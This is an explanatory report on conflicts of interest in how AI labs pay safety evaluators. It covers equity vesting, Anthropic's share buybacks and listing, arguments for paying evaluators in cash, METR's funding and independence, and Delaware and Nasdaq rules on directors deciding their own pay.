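# Conflicts of interest in pay decisions for safety staff at AI labs

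## How safety staff at AI labs are paid, and who decides

A person has a conflict of interest when private gain could sway a judgement they owe to someone else. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, create such conflicts when they pay the people who check those models partly in company shares. These evaluators owe the lab an honest finding about whether a model is dangerous, but a finding that delays the model's release may also lower the value of their shares. The executives and directors who set pay often hold far more of the same shares. Company law and company policies deal with conflicts over pay mainly through recusal, which means that anyone who stands to gain or lose personally from a decision stays out of the discussion and the vote.

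Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to disclose much of its pay system before it became a listed company on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) treats the listing as a test of who can restrain an AI company. On 30 June 2026, holders of Anthropic's stock options had a paper gain of $98.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. About $48 billion of that gain was in options that holders had not yet earned the right to use.

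### From grant to sale

Equity is an ownership stake in the employer, which labs grant as shares, options or restricted stock units (RSUs). For example, a hypothetical evaluator, Ines, joins a private lab and receives 48,000 options and 8,000 RSUs on top of her salary. Each option is a right to buy one share at a price the lab sets on the day of the grant, here $5. If a share is later worth $25, she gains $20 from each option she uses, but she gains nothing by using them if the share falls below $5. Each RSU is a promise of one share once she has met stated conditions. She pays nothing for it, so it has some value as long as the shares do.

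She owns none of this equity on her first day. It becomes hers as it vests, usually with time served. Her options vest over four years with a one-year cliff, the minimum time she must stay before any equity vests. If she leaves in month 11, she gets none of the options. In month 12 a quarter of them, 12,000, vest at once, and another 1,000 vest every month after that. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* article on executives' pay describes a real grant that follows this pattern. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has 14 million options at $1.30 each, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Some labs have shortened or dropped the cliff.

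RSUs at a private company often carry a condition besides length of service. Most of Anthropic's required both four years of service and an effective registration statement for its public offering, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. An engineer three years into the job therefore had no shares from those RSUs until the listing went through. Everyone who held them, including anyone whose safety findings might have delayed the listing, had a personal interest in it going ahead.

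In her third year Ines gets an offer from a competitor, and her lab responds with a retention award, which is extra pay or equity that an employee receives only by staying for a set period. Ines will get 10,000 more RSUs if she stays two more years. Ordinary grants come with the job, but somebody has to choose who gets a retention award, and that gives them some power over the people they choose.

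She still can't easily sell, because a private company's shares have no open market. Staff wait for a tender offer, an organised chance to sell some of their shares. Suppose one had come in month 24, when 24,000 of her options had vested, and let her sell a fifth of those at $25. She would have sold 4,800 and made $96,000 before tax. Her other 43,200 options would have had a paper gain of $864,000, more than half of which depended on her staying.

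After a listing, staff can sell their shares only gradually. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic allowed eligible staff to transfer up to 10% of their restricted shares from the first trading day and a further 35% after the company released its annual results for 2026. The workforce had grown from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026. At least four in five employees had therefore been there less than two years, and those on a four-year vesting schedule still had most of their first grant to earn.

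### Anthropic's 2025 buyback

In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former employees with at least two years' service. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, up to a limit of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price matched the $61.5 billion valuation from the company's March funding round, and the purchase totaled several hundred million dollars. *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* (McKay) gives the same terms and calls the buyback the company's first. Both articles rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, so they count as one source. The prospectus (the document a company publishes for investors before it sells them shares) later confirmed that a buyback took place in June 2025.

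The $2 million cap affected only people with more than $10 million in shares, because the 20% limit already held everyone else to $2 million or less. The service rule divided staff more. An employee with 20 months' service could not sell any shares in this sale, and had a reason to stay on good terms with the company until the next one. But Anthropic let former employees sell too, so a researcher who had resigned after two years could still take part.

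Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, each received $1.15 million from the buyback, which Financial Express lists as part of their pay for the year. The price, cap and service rule of a tender offer determine who gets cash and how much, even though the offer looks like a financing transaction. The people with authority over those terms may be sellers themselves. When the company is the buyer, a high price also costs every holder who doesn't sell.

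Anthropic changed the design the next year. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reported a plan under which outside investors would buy the shares and the service requirement would fall to 12 months. That sale closed in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, for a total of about $4.66 billion. Seven months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*. Employees who sold in April missed the higher price, but they also had less money at stake in the company's next release.

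### Whose work is safety-relevant

Safety-relevant staff are the employees and officers whose work can delay, limit or stop the training or release of a model. California's whistleblower law protects a narrower group, the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Evaluators such as Ines test what a model can do. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Alignment researchers study whether a model behaves as its developers intended, and how to train it to do so. Heads of safety decide which findings to raise with executives and how forcefully. Some labs also make a named officer responsible for their safety framework, the policy on what the lab must do before it trains or releases a more dangerous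 model. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision with the chief executive on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead.

Directors on a board's safety committee also belong in this discussion. They are not employees, but the company pays them, and their judgement can hold up a release too.

Safety staff hold vastly different amounts of equity. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who works on reverse-engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, holds about 242.9 million shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. Those shares are worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A newly hired evaluator may have no vested equity. Describing both as "safety staff with equity" is accurate but omits most of what matters about their incentives.

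### The chain of pay decisions

In a typical company, Ines's manager rates her work and proposes a raise, a further equity grant or a retention award. He holds equity himself, and his next promotion may depend on shipping the model she is testing, although he gains nothing directly from the size of her grant. An executive above him divides a pool of equity among the teams and approves unusual awards. That executive usually has a bigger stake in the launch and more to explain if it is delayed.

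The compensation committee is the group of directors that sets or recommends executives' pay and oversees equity plans, including the one Ines's grants come from. It will probably never discuss her by name. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs Anthropic's committee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* article on the pay of directors and trustees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names two members of the board's safety and risk committee, and he is one of them. He therefore helps oversee both the executives' pay and the safety of their models. This could be useful, since he can push for pay to reflect the safety record. But he also has a financial interest of his own, because under Anthropic's policy a director who chairs a committee earns $130,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock awards.

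The full board makes the decisions from which its own members stand to gain the most. In February 2026 Anthropic's board approved new equity for Dario and Daniela Amodei, including 2,374,010 RSUs each, worth about $42 million per person at $17.66 a share, the exercise price of the accompanying options. Both siblings are directors, so each had a personal interest in their own award and arguably in the other's. Fees for outside directors raise the same problem for more people, because every outside director stands to receive them.

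The last group with a say is the shareholders, who elect directors and, in listed companies, usually vote on equity plans. Anthropic's new plan can add shares every year from 2027 to 2036, up to 5% of the outstanding stock each time. Employees who own shares gain from a larger pool, but it reduces outside investors' percentage of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the Founder LLC's share of the general vote at 50.1%. The seven co-founders set up this company to vote jointly, and its members include the Amodeis and Olah. A co-founder can therefore be an employee, a large shareholder and a voter in the controlling block at the same time.

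The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. Financial Express reports that each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, that this pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions, and that trustees may not hold its shares. The trustees have the least to gain from a launch of anyone in the chain, but they are far removed from Ines's annual review.

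### Three conflicts, and how far recusal reaches

There are three conflicts of interest in this chain. *Self-set pay* arises when people decide, or help to decide, their own pay. *Product-linked pay* arises when a person's pay depends on the product they assess. *Pay leverage* is a manager's power to use pay to favour staff who go along and punish those who object.

Recusal works well when people set their own pay, because the conflict lies in a single decision, with a date and a named beneficiary, that other people can make. When a board votes on the chief executive's RSUs, he can leave the room, and the remaining directors still have the information they need. Recusal is weaker if those directors owe him their seats, and it fails when a whole board votes on its own fees, because nobody would be left to vote. Even then, the conflict is confined to an identifiable vote, which the company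 could hand to somebody else.

With product-linked pay there is no such vote. Ines took no part in setting her grant, so she had no decision to recuse herself from. The conflict appears months later, when she writes up her tests. Suppose a delay would cut the share price from $25 to $22.50, a paper loss of $108,000 on her 43,200 remaining options. Suppose also that releasing the model now carries some chance of a disaster that would push the shares below $5 and wipe out the options' whole $864,000 value, and that the delay would remove this risk. If she cared only about her options, she would favour release whenever she put the chance of disaster below 12.5%, which is $108,000 divided by $864,000. Her equity does give her a reason to fear a disaster, but only because of her own loss, not the harm to anyone else.

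Recusing her would remove this conflict, but it would also prevent the evaluation. A lab that barred every equity holder from judging its models would exclude most of the people who understand them. The conflict is greater for Anthropic's chief executive, whom the company's policy names as one of the two people who make the final determination on risk. He also cannot protect himself against a fall in the share price, because Anthropic forbids its executives to hedge their shares. Investors generally like such bans because they keep executives exposed to the company's fortunes, but that exposure creates a conflict of interest for an executive who also decides whether a release is safe.

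Recusal rules also fail to catch pay leverage because the manager doesn't appear to have a conflict of interest. He would receive none of the retention award that he declines to propose for Ines. His interest is in the launch, while a recusal rule for pay decisions applies to people who benefit from the payment. Recusing him would also remove the person who knows her work best. The leverage is also hard to detect. A bad rating after she objects to a release may be retaliation or a fair view of her work, and an award that nobody proposed leaves no record. Having someone outside the product team set her pay would help, but the lab would have to reorganise who holds power over her every year, which is a much larger change than recusing her manager from one decision.

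Vesting gives safety staff more to lose by objecting. If the lab dismissed Ines in month 24, she would ordinarily lose her 24,000 unvested options, a paper gain of $480,000. Anthropic's top executives have some protection against this. Financial Express reports that, under agreements they signed in October 2026, the Amodeis and Rao receive an extra 12 months of vesting on their time-based awards if the company dismisses them without cause. The same term would save Ines 12,000 options, or $240,000. Sharma worries about a safety team "left arguing with people whose targets depend on the launch", and he wants boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including its effect on compensation, before they approve a launch. Directors would then at least know how much they are asking their own evaluators to give up.

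## The argument over paying safety evaluators in equity

The most direct answer to product-linked pay is to stop paying evaluators in shares. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, an essay that AI safety researchers were discussing by September 2024, notes that nearly all staff at AI companies get much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so anyone whose job is to warn of danger stands to lose a lot of money by doing so. The essay calls this an "extreme conflict of interest" that companies could avoid by paying risk evaluators in cash.

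The essay's argument is about incentives, and it names no evaluator who softened a finding to protect their shares. The best measurements of how much such a stake sways people who check others' work come from older professions such as auditing.

Some readers replied that labs pay in equity because they lack the cash to pay entirely in cash. One estimated that a mid-level researcher earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of a thousand such people with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. But few of those people evaluate risk, and doing the same for 50 evaluators would cost about $28 million a year. Anthropic could have afforded this, since it spent several hundred million dollars on its 2025 buyback.

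The objection that equity also attracts staff is harder to answer. Anthropic's shares more than tripled between the April 2026 sale and the listing, and candidates who expect another rise will want more cash in place of shares than the shares are worth today. A lab that refuses to pay the difference will lose some of them to teams that still offer equity.

Another argument for paying evaluators in equity is that they should have as much to lose as everyone else. When an evaluator with a large stake recommends a stop, colleagues can see that the evaluator stands to lose money and may take the warning more seriously. They may also listen more readily to an evaluator paid on the same terms as they are than to one the lab has set apart. However, a lab ought to act on the estimate of risk regardless of what it cost the person who made it, and a well-run lab would. In a badly run lab, the evaluator's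 stake might make a warning more persuasive, but it also makes the evaluator less likely to give one.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, had to weigh these points when he left a large grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) responded to the case for cash by agreeing that the conflict is real and saying it was greatest for leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He also distinguished two policies that are both called refusing equity. Under the first, a lab pays safety staff in cash and keeps their total pay level with everyone else's. Under the second, safety staff give up their equity and get nothing in return, a large pay cut that would push strong researchers towards making models more capable. The objection that lower pay would weaken safety teams applies only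 to the second policy, and the essay proposes the first.

Carlsmith planned to accept his equity for now, and to sell it or give it up if his role or his view of the downsides changed. He gave weight to what he could donate and to his own security, freedom and family. He also noted that employees without equity can be biased, because they may keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

### What one recommendation costs

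The remaining reply is that long-term shareholders also lose from a disaster, so equity gives evaluators a reason to be careful. An invented example shows how much effect that reason can have. Marek, a senior colleague of Ines, has $3 million of unvested RSUs, which vest in 12 quarterly instalments of $250,000. He is deciding whether to recommend a delay that would cut the company's value by 10%. The table gives his loss if he recommends the delay and the lab agrees, first if the fall is permanent and then if the price recovers after six months.

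| How Marek takes his pay | Permanent 10% fall | Six-month 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Equity, kept after vesting | $300,000 | $0 |
| Equity, sold at vesting | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| The same sum in cash | $0 | $0 |

Selling at vesting doesn't help Marek if the fall is permanent, because he can't sell shares that haven't vested. If the fall is temporary, selling leaves him slightly worse off. Two instalments vest while the price is down, and he loses $25,000 on each, whereas a colleague who kept the shares could wait for the recovery. If Marek had held options on Ines's terms with the same paper gain, a permanent fall would have cost him $375,000.

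These figures assume that the lab follows his advice. If his advice has a 20% chance of turning a release into a delay, his expected loss on the shares is $60,000. An officer who makes the final decision faces the full $300,000, so among people with the same holding, those with more influence over the decision have a larger conflict of interest.

Paying the evaluator in cash would not remove the career risk. Suppose objecting adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the lab dismisses him, and he would then lose all his unvested pay. If his $3 million were cash on the same vesting schedule, objecting would still cost him $150,000 in expectation. With equity the total is about $207,000, so switching to cash would remove a little over a quarter of the cost. The $150,000 is a high estimate, since a new employer would replace some of what he lost. If it replaced two-thirds, the expected cost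 under cash would be $50,000.

Now add the disaster. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the model on time makes the shares worthless, and suppose the delay would remove that risk. If Marek keeps quiet, his equity has an expected value of

$3 million × (1 − *p*).

If he objects, it has an expected value of

0.95 × [0.2 × $2.7 million + 0.8 × $3 million × (1 − *p*)].

The two are equal when *p* is about 29%. If Marek cared only about his equity, he would say nothing below that point. Without the career risk, he would object whenever *p* was above 10%. Most of the gap arises because he risks dismissal whether or not anyone listens to him, while his advice protects his shares only if the lab follows it.

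Cash is better than equity only when *p* is below about 8%. With deferred cash, objecting costs Marek $150,000 however dangerous the model is, because this example assumes the lab could still pay after a disaster. With equity, objecting costs him more than that when *p* is small, but the cost falls as *p* rises. So the reply about long-term shareholders has some force when an evaluator thinks a disaster fairly likely. It has much less when the chance of catastrophe is 1%, which the public would find intolerable but which lowers the expected value of Marek's shares by only $30,000.

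### Comparing the remedies

People in Marek's position have considered several remedies, including cash, but none deals with all three conflicts in the chain of pay decisions.

| Remedy | Self-set pay | Product-linked pay | Pay leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay | Stays | Removed for new pay | Stays |
| Sale at vesting | Stays | Removed for vested shares only | Stays |
| Blind trust | Stays | Removed once the trustee has sold | Stays |
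| Pledge to charity | Stays | Reduced | Stays |
| Pay set outside the reporting line | Removed if the person had a say | Stays | Mostly removed |

A lab that wants to pay evaluators in cash has to decide who counts as an evaluator. A researcher who spends half the year training models and half testing them fits neither pay scale, and staff may avoid moving into evaluation if it means giving up their shares. The policy also does little to change the incentives of people with the final say, such as Anthropic's chief executive, who would keep a large existing holding. And managers can withhold a cash bonus as easily as a grant of RSUs.

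When Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed his own Google stock, the simplest advice he received was to sell it as it vested. One respondent argued that he should sell for diversification alone, and estimated that an investor with fairly ordinary attitudes to risk should be willing to give up about 4% a year to avoid keeping everything in one very large company. The respondent guessed that the conflict of interest mattered less than that, but admitted having no concrete basis for the guess. Turner's case was easier than Marek's. Google's shares trade every day, while staff at a private lab have to wait for a tender offer to sell. Google also has so many other businesses that delaying one model would probably move its share price very little. A hedge, a trade that pays out when the shares fall, could cancel the remaining exposure from unvested equity, but Google's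 insider trading rules ban employees from hedging its stock.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages a person's assets without telling that person what the trust holds. The arrangement suits a politician with a mixed portfolio, but Marek would know what was in the trust until enough time had passed for the trustee to sell what he had put in. If the lab were private, the trustee might not find a buyer. Marek's unvested RSUs would normally have to stay outside the trust because he could not transfer them yet.

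A pledge to charity changes who gets the money. If Marek pledged half his equity, a permanent 10% fall would cost him $150,000 and his chosen charities another $150,000. The more he cares about those charities, the less the pledge reduces his conflict of interest, and people who make large pledges usually care a great deal. A donor who plans to fund AI safety research can even see a profitable release as a safety measure. Very wealthy donors also keep large personal stakes. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, but a fifth of Christopher Olah's roughly $20 billion holding is still $4 billion, and a 10% fall would reduce that by $400 million. Donors also keep their voting rights until they transfer the shares.

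Of the five remedies, only moving pay decisions outside the reporting line addresses the manager's power over Ines. A committee that isn't responsible for a launch could set her raise and decide on her retention award. It would still need her manager's view of her work, so he would keep some influence. The value of her existing shares would also still depend on the product. A lab that combined this remedy with cash pay would address most of an ordinary evaluator's conflicts, but it would have to run a second pay system. It would also still need recusal for executives who help set their own pay.

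### Evaluators who take no pay from the lab

A lab can also let people it doesn't employ make some of the safety judgements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and assesses developers' claims about their safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies and named METR as a suitable one, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture.

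These six people are not paid in lab shares, and no Anthropic manager decides their raises. METR depends on donations and earns a small additional income from a contract with the European AI Office. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs or at their direction. The rule used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, wrote in an earlier fundraising note that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

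Some of those incentives remain. Labs give METR free access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units that measure how much a model is used, and could withdraw both. Anthropic's agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, so a harsh report could make renewal less likely.

Evaluators may also want to work at a lab one day. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of some American professors. METR can compete on pay better than a university can. It had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes said its main shortage was talent, not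 money. An organisation in that position risks less by offending a donor.

### The claims about METR's funders

That accusation came on 14 September 2026, days after Amodei's proposal. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success, concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", and called for a congressional investigation. His argument concerns Anthropic stock that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put into his family's charity, the Good Ventures Foundation. Bass says that the stock grew in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. He also says that the foundation is the dominant funder of a network of organisations that fund METR, and argues that these funders would fail if Anthropic did.

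Good evidence supports the first step. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes a reply in which Moskovitz said that the couple's Anthropic shares "are entirely in our foundation" and bring no personal benefit. Protos attributes the $500 million figure to a Forbes estimate and says it has not evaluated whether Bass's claims are true. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also describes a transfer of roughly that size in 2025.

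The $7.7 billion figure is much less certain. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and 0.8% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 is $7.72 billion. Bass's figure matches the top of that range, so the real stake may be smaller. His claim that it makes up most of the portfolio is also unconfirmed. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private holdings into general categories and doesn't name Anthropic.

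The link to METR is the weakest part of the public evidence. METR's list of supporters includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and The Audacious Project, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures, and it was called Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith worked there. FAR.AI, another AI safety research organisation, does list Coefficient Giving among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

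But METR's list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine money from donors METR doesn't name. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among METR's funders in 2024, and that foundation also passes on money for many donors. Some of Moskovitz's money could have reached METR by these routes, but nobody has published a figure.

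METR states in its conflict policy, according to Protos, that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This contradicts the literal claim about a payroll. It doesn't rule out the indirect dependence that Bass describes, because a ban on gifts from lab employees doesn't cover a foundation that owns lab shares. Even so, that dependence would be much weaker than Marek's. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would reduce a $7.7 billion stake by about $770 million, but METR would lose money only if the foundation supported it, directly or through others, and then cut that support. METR received $71 million in new commitments from all its donors over six months.

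Personal ties add to the concern about conflicts of interest. A commenter on Bass's post pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Several METR staff used to work at the labs it assesses.

Protos also reports accusations of "curiously positive safety reviews", and METR's published work gives some evidence on that. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey the company cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a negative one, and said that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. An evaluator that simply protected its funders' investment would be unlikely to publish such criticism. But thezvi's October 2026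 commentary, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that risk is low. An honest evaluator could reach that conclusion, but so could one that had learned to criticise a lab's reasoning without disputing its verdict. METR could settle much of the factual dispute by publishing how much of its money comes from donors who own shares in the labs it assesses.

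## Legal rules that exclude people from deciding their own pay

No American law stops a lab from paying its evaluators in shares. The rules on conflicts over pay mostly cover people who set their own pay. A few of these rules bar the interested person from being present when the decision is made. Others let that person stay and even vote, as long as enough people with nothing to gain agree.

### Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law

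Anthropic, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Its directors owe it a duty of care, which requires them to make informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests above their own. When a board grants RSUs to a chief executive who is also a director, the company is making a deal with one of the people who run it. A shareholder who thinks the grant is excessive can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court.

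Section 144 gives directors and officers a safe harbour, a set of conditions that defeats such a suit. Under the current text, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a court can neither award damages against them nor order another remedy because of the conflict if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The board or a committee knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, with a majority of its disinterested directors in favour.
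- Disinterested shareholders, informed and free from coercion, approved it by a majority of the votes they cast.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

Suppose a chief executive and his sister both sit on a seven-member board that is voting on new RSUs for him. A disinterested director can't be a party to the deal, have a material interest in it, or have a material relationship with someone who does. Family ties can be material relationships, so probably only five directors are disinterested, and at least three of them must vote for the award. If four of the seven weren't disinterested, a committee of at least two disinterested directors would have to approve or recommend it.

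Section 144 encourages boards to have a disinterested majority approve the chief executive's pay, but it doesn't require him to recuse himself. Interested directors count towards the quorum, and an award approved by a disinterested majority is protected even if he negotiated it and voted for it. A board that skips this approval doesn't break the law, but it gives up a defence and may have to prove in court that the award was fair.

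The Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) strengthened this protection. Previously, approval meant only that a deal was not void just because of the conflict, and a judge could still ask whether the directors had breached their duties. Now a proper approval can end the case. The act also tightened some conditions for approval, for example by counting only disinterested shareholders' votes.

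It also made directors' independence harder to challenge at listed companies. If the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, the court presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise, and it is not enough that an interested person put the director on the board. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive can therefore approve the chief executive's pay.

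Separate conditions apply to controlling shareholders, including anyone with a majority of the votes for directors. People who act together under an agreement can form a control group. Anthropic's seven co-founders, whose Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the general vote, seem to fit that description. An award to one of them would then arguably need approval by a disinterested committee that can negotiate and reject it, a vote of disinterested shareholders, or proof of fairness. An ordinary vote of the full board would not protect the award.

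The amendments took effect on 25 March 2025 but also cover earlier deals, unless a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the amendments in a suit claiming that the company had overpaid for an asset. He argued that the safe harbours unconstitutionally reduced the Delaware Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims. At his request, the court referred the constitutional questions to the state's Supreme Court in its *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025).

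The justices unanimously upheld the amendments on 27 February 2026, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* (2026) reports. They reasoned that the legislature had changed the standard for granting relief without removing the court's power to hear cases, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. They also held that the change destroyed no vested right. The ruling settles that the safe harbours are valid, but the justices did not apply one to a pay award.

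Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* concludes from another case, *Dodiya v. Franklin*, that section 144 won't protect a board whose process was grossly negligent or reckless. Claims against the chief executive and executive chairman survived a motion to dismiss. The court dismissed the claims against five outside directors because an exculpation provision in the charter shielded them from paying damages for carelessness. An executive can therefore lose the safe harbour because of a poor board process, even if the outside directors pay no damages.

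### When a whole board pays itself

Recusal doesn't help when every director benefits. Delaware boards can set their own pay, so any check has to come from shareholders or a judge. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *In Re Investors Bancorp, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2017), which concerned a bank holding company.

In June 2015 the company's shareholders approved a plan that reserved about 30.9 million shares for awards to its 1,800 officers, employees, directors and service providers. The plan capped the outside directors' combined portion at 30% but let the company decide the actual awards. Three days after the vote, the compensation committee held the first of four meetings that produced awards worth about $51.7 million in total for the 12 directors. The ten outside directors received an average of $2.16 million each, about 16 times their average pay for 2014. The chief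 executive received $16.7 million. According to the shareholders who sued, he and the chief operating officer attended the meeting that approved their awards, and the chief operating officer proposed the amounts.

The directors replied that the shareholders had already agreed, since more than 96% of the voting shares had backed the plan. A lower court accepted this because the plan limited what directors could take. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that shareholder approval protects directors if the shareholders approved the specific awards, or if the plan fixed the amounts and left the directors no choice. Approval of general limits doesn't protect awards that directors choose for themselves. If a shareholder properly alleges that the directors abused that choice, the directors must prove that both the process and the price were fair. At that stage the court had to assume that the allegations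 were true, so it didn't decide whether these awards were excessive.

A shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue before suing on the company's behalf. The outside directors also argued that they could judge such a request fairly if it concerned only the two executives' awards and not their own. The court found this implausible because they would have had to question grants they had made to themselves in the same round of meetings. Such cases can cost directors personally. Tesla's outside directors agreed to return cash, stock and options to settle a suit over their pay, Justia reports.

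The 2025 amendments leave most of these rules in place. If every director receives an award, the board can't form a committee of two disinterested directors, so it still needs a shareholder vote or proof of fairness. But section 144 no longer requires shareholders to approve a deal "specifically", so a board could argue that a vote on a general plan covers every award under it. That argument would conflict with the reasoning in *Investors Bancorp*, and the section still requires approval of the "act or transaction", which most naturally means the individual award.

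Labs can reduce the risk by having shareholders vote on fixed sums. Anthropic's policy of paying a committee chair $325,000 a year in stock awards, for example, leaves little to discretion. But shareholder approval would protect the directors only if disinterested shareholders had approved that amount.

### Share ownership at a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires such a company's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit. Directors voting on whether to delay a dangerous model would need to balance these interests.

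A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) describes this as a safe harbour. Under section 365, owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest in such a decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. A director with $10 million in shares could therefore vote against a delay that would cut the shares' value by $1 million and still count as disinterested.

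Section 144 has a similar limit. Its definition of a material interest excludes benefits that shareholders receive generally. A $200,000 bonus due to the same director on the day of release could create a legal conflict because other shareholders would not receive it, even though the director had five times as much at stake in shares. Product-linked pay in the form of ordinary equity therefore falls mostly outside Delaware's definition of a conflict, however large the holding.

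Without the rule, a shareholder could accuse nearly every director with stock of a conflict whenever the board weighed profit against its mission, and many boards would have nobody left to vote. But the rule only determines when a court should step in, so it is no reason to think that a director with $10 million in shares judges a release as impartially as one with none.

The duty to balance is also hard to enforce. If directors without a conflict balance the interests badly, this doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of exculpation and indemnity unless the charter provides otherwise. People harmed by a model can't sue for a breach of the duty, because the directors don't owe it to them. Shareholders can sue only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

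At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19.3 billion. At the offer price of $83, a $2 million holding is only about 24,100 shares. The listing therefore made it feasible for long-serving employees with large holdings to sue. Unexercised options and unvested RSUs would not count toward the threshold, since neither is an outstanding share.

Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes the case law on these duties as scarce and discusses a recent exception, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have a duty to seek the best price when control of the company changes hands. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that the public benefit form adds much. Directors of an ordinary company can already put safety first if they can plausibly justify it as good for long-term value, and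 judges rarely second-guess them. If Weiss is right, section 365 mainly confirms a freedom that directors already had.

### Nasdaq's rules

Stock exchange rules don't apply to a private lab until it lists, and the people who approve pay there may be its investors. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that investors in a typical venture-backed startup can control the board and, through it, decisions on compensation and stock options.

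Nasdaq requires a compensation committee of at least two directors, all independent, to set or recommend executive officers' pay. The chief executive may not be present while the committee discusses or votes on his or her pay. This is stricter than section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which would let the chief executive stay.

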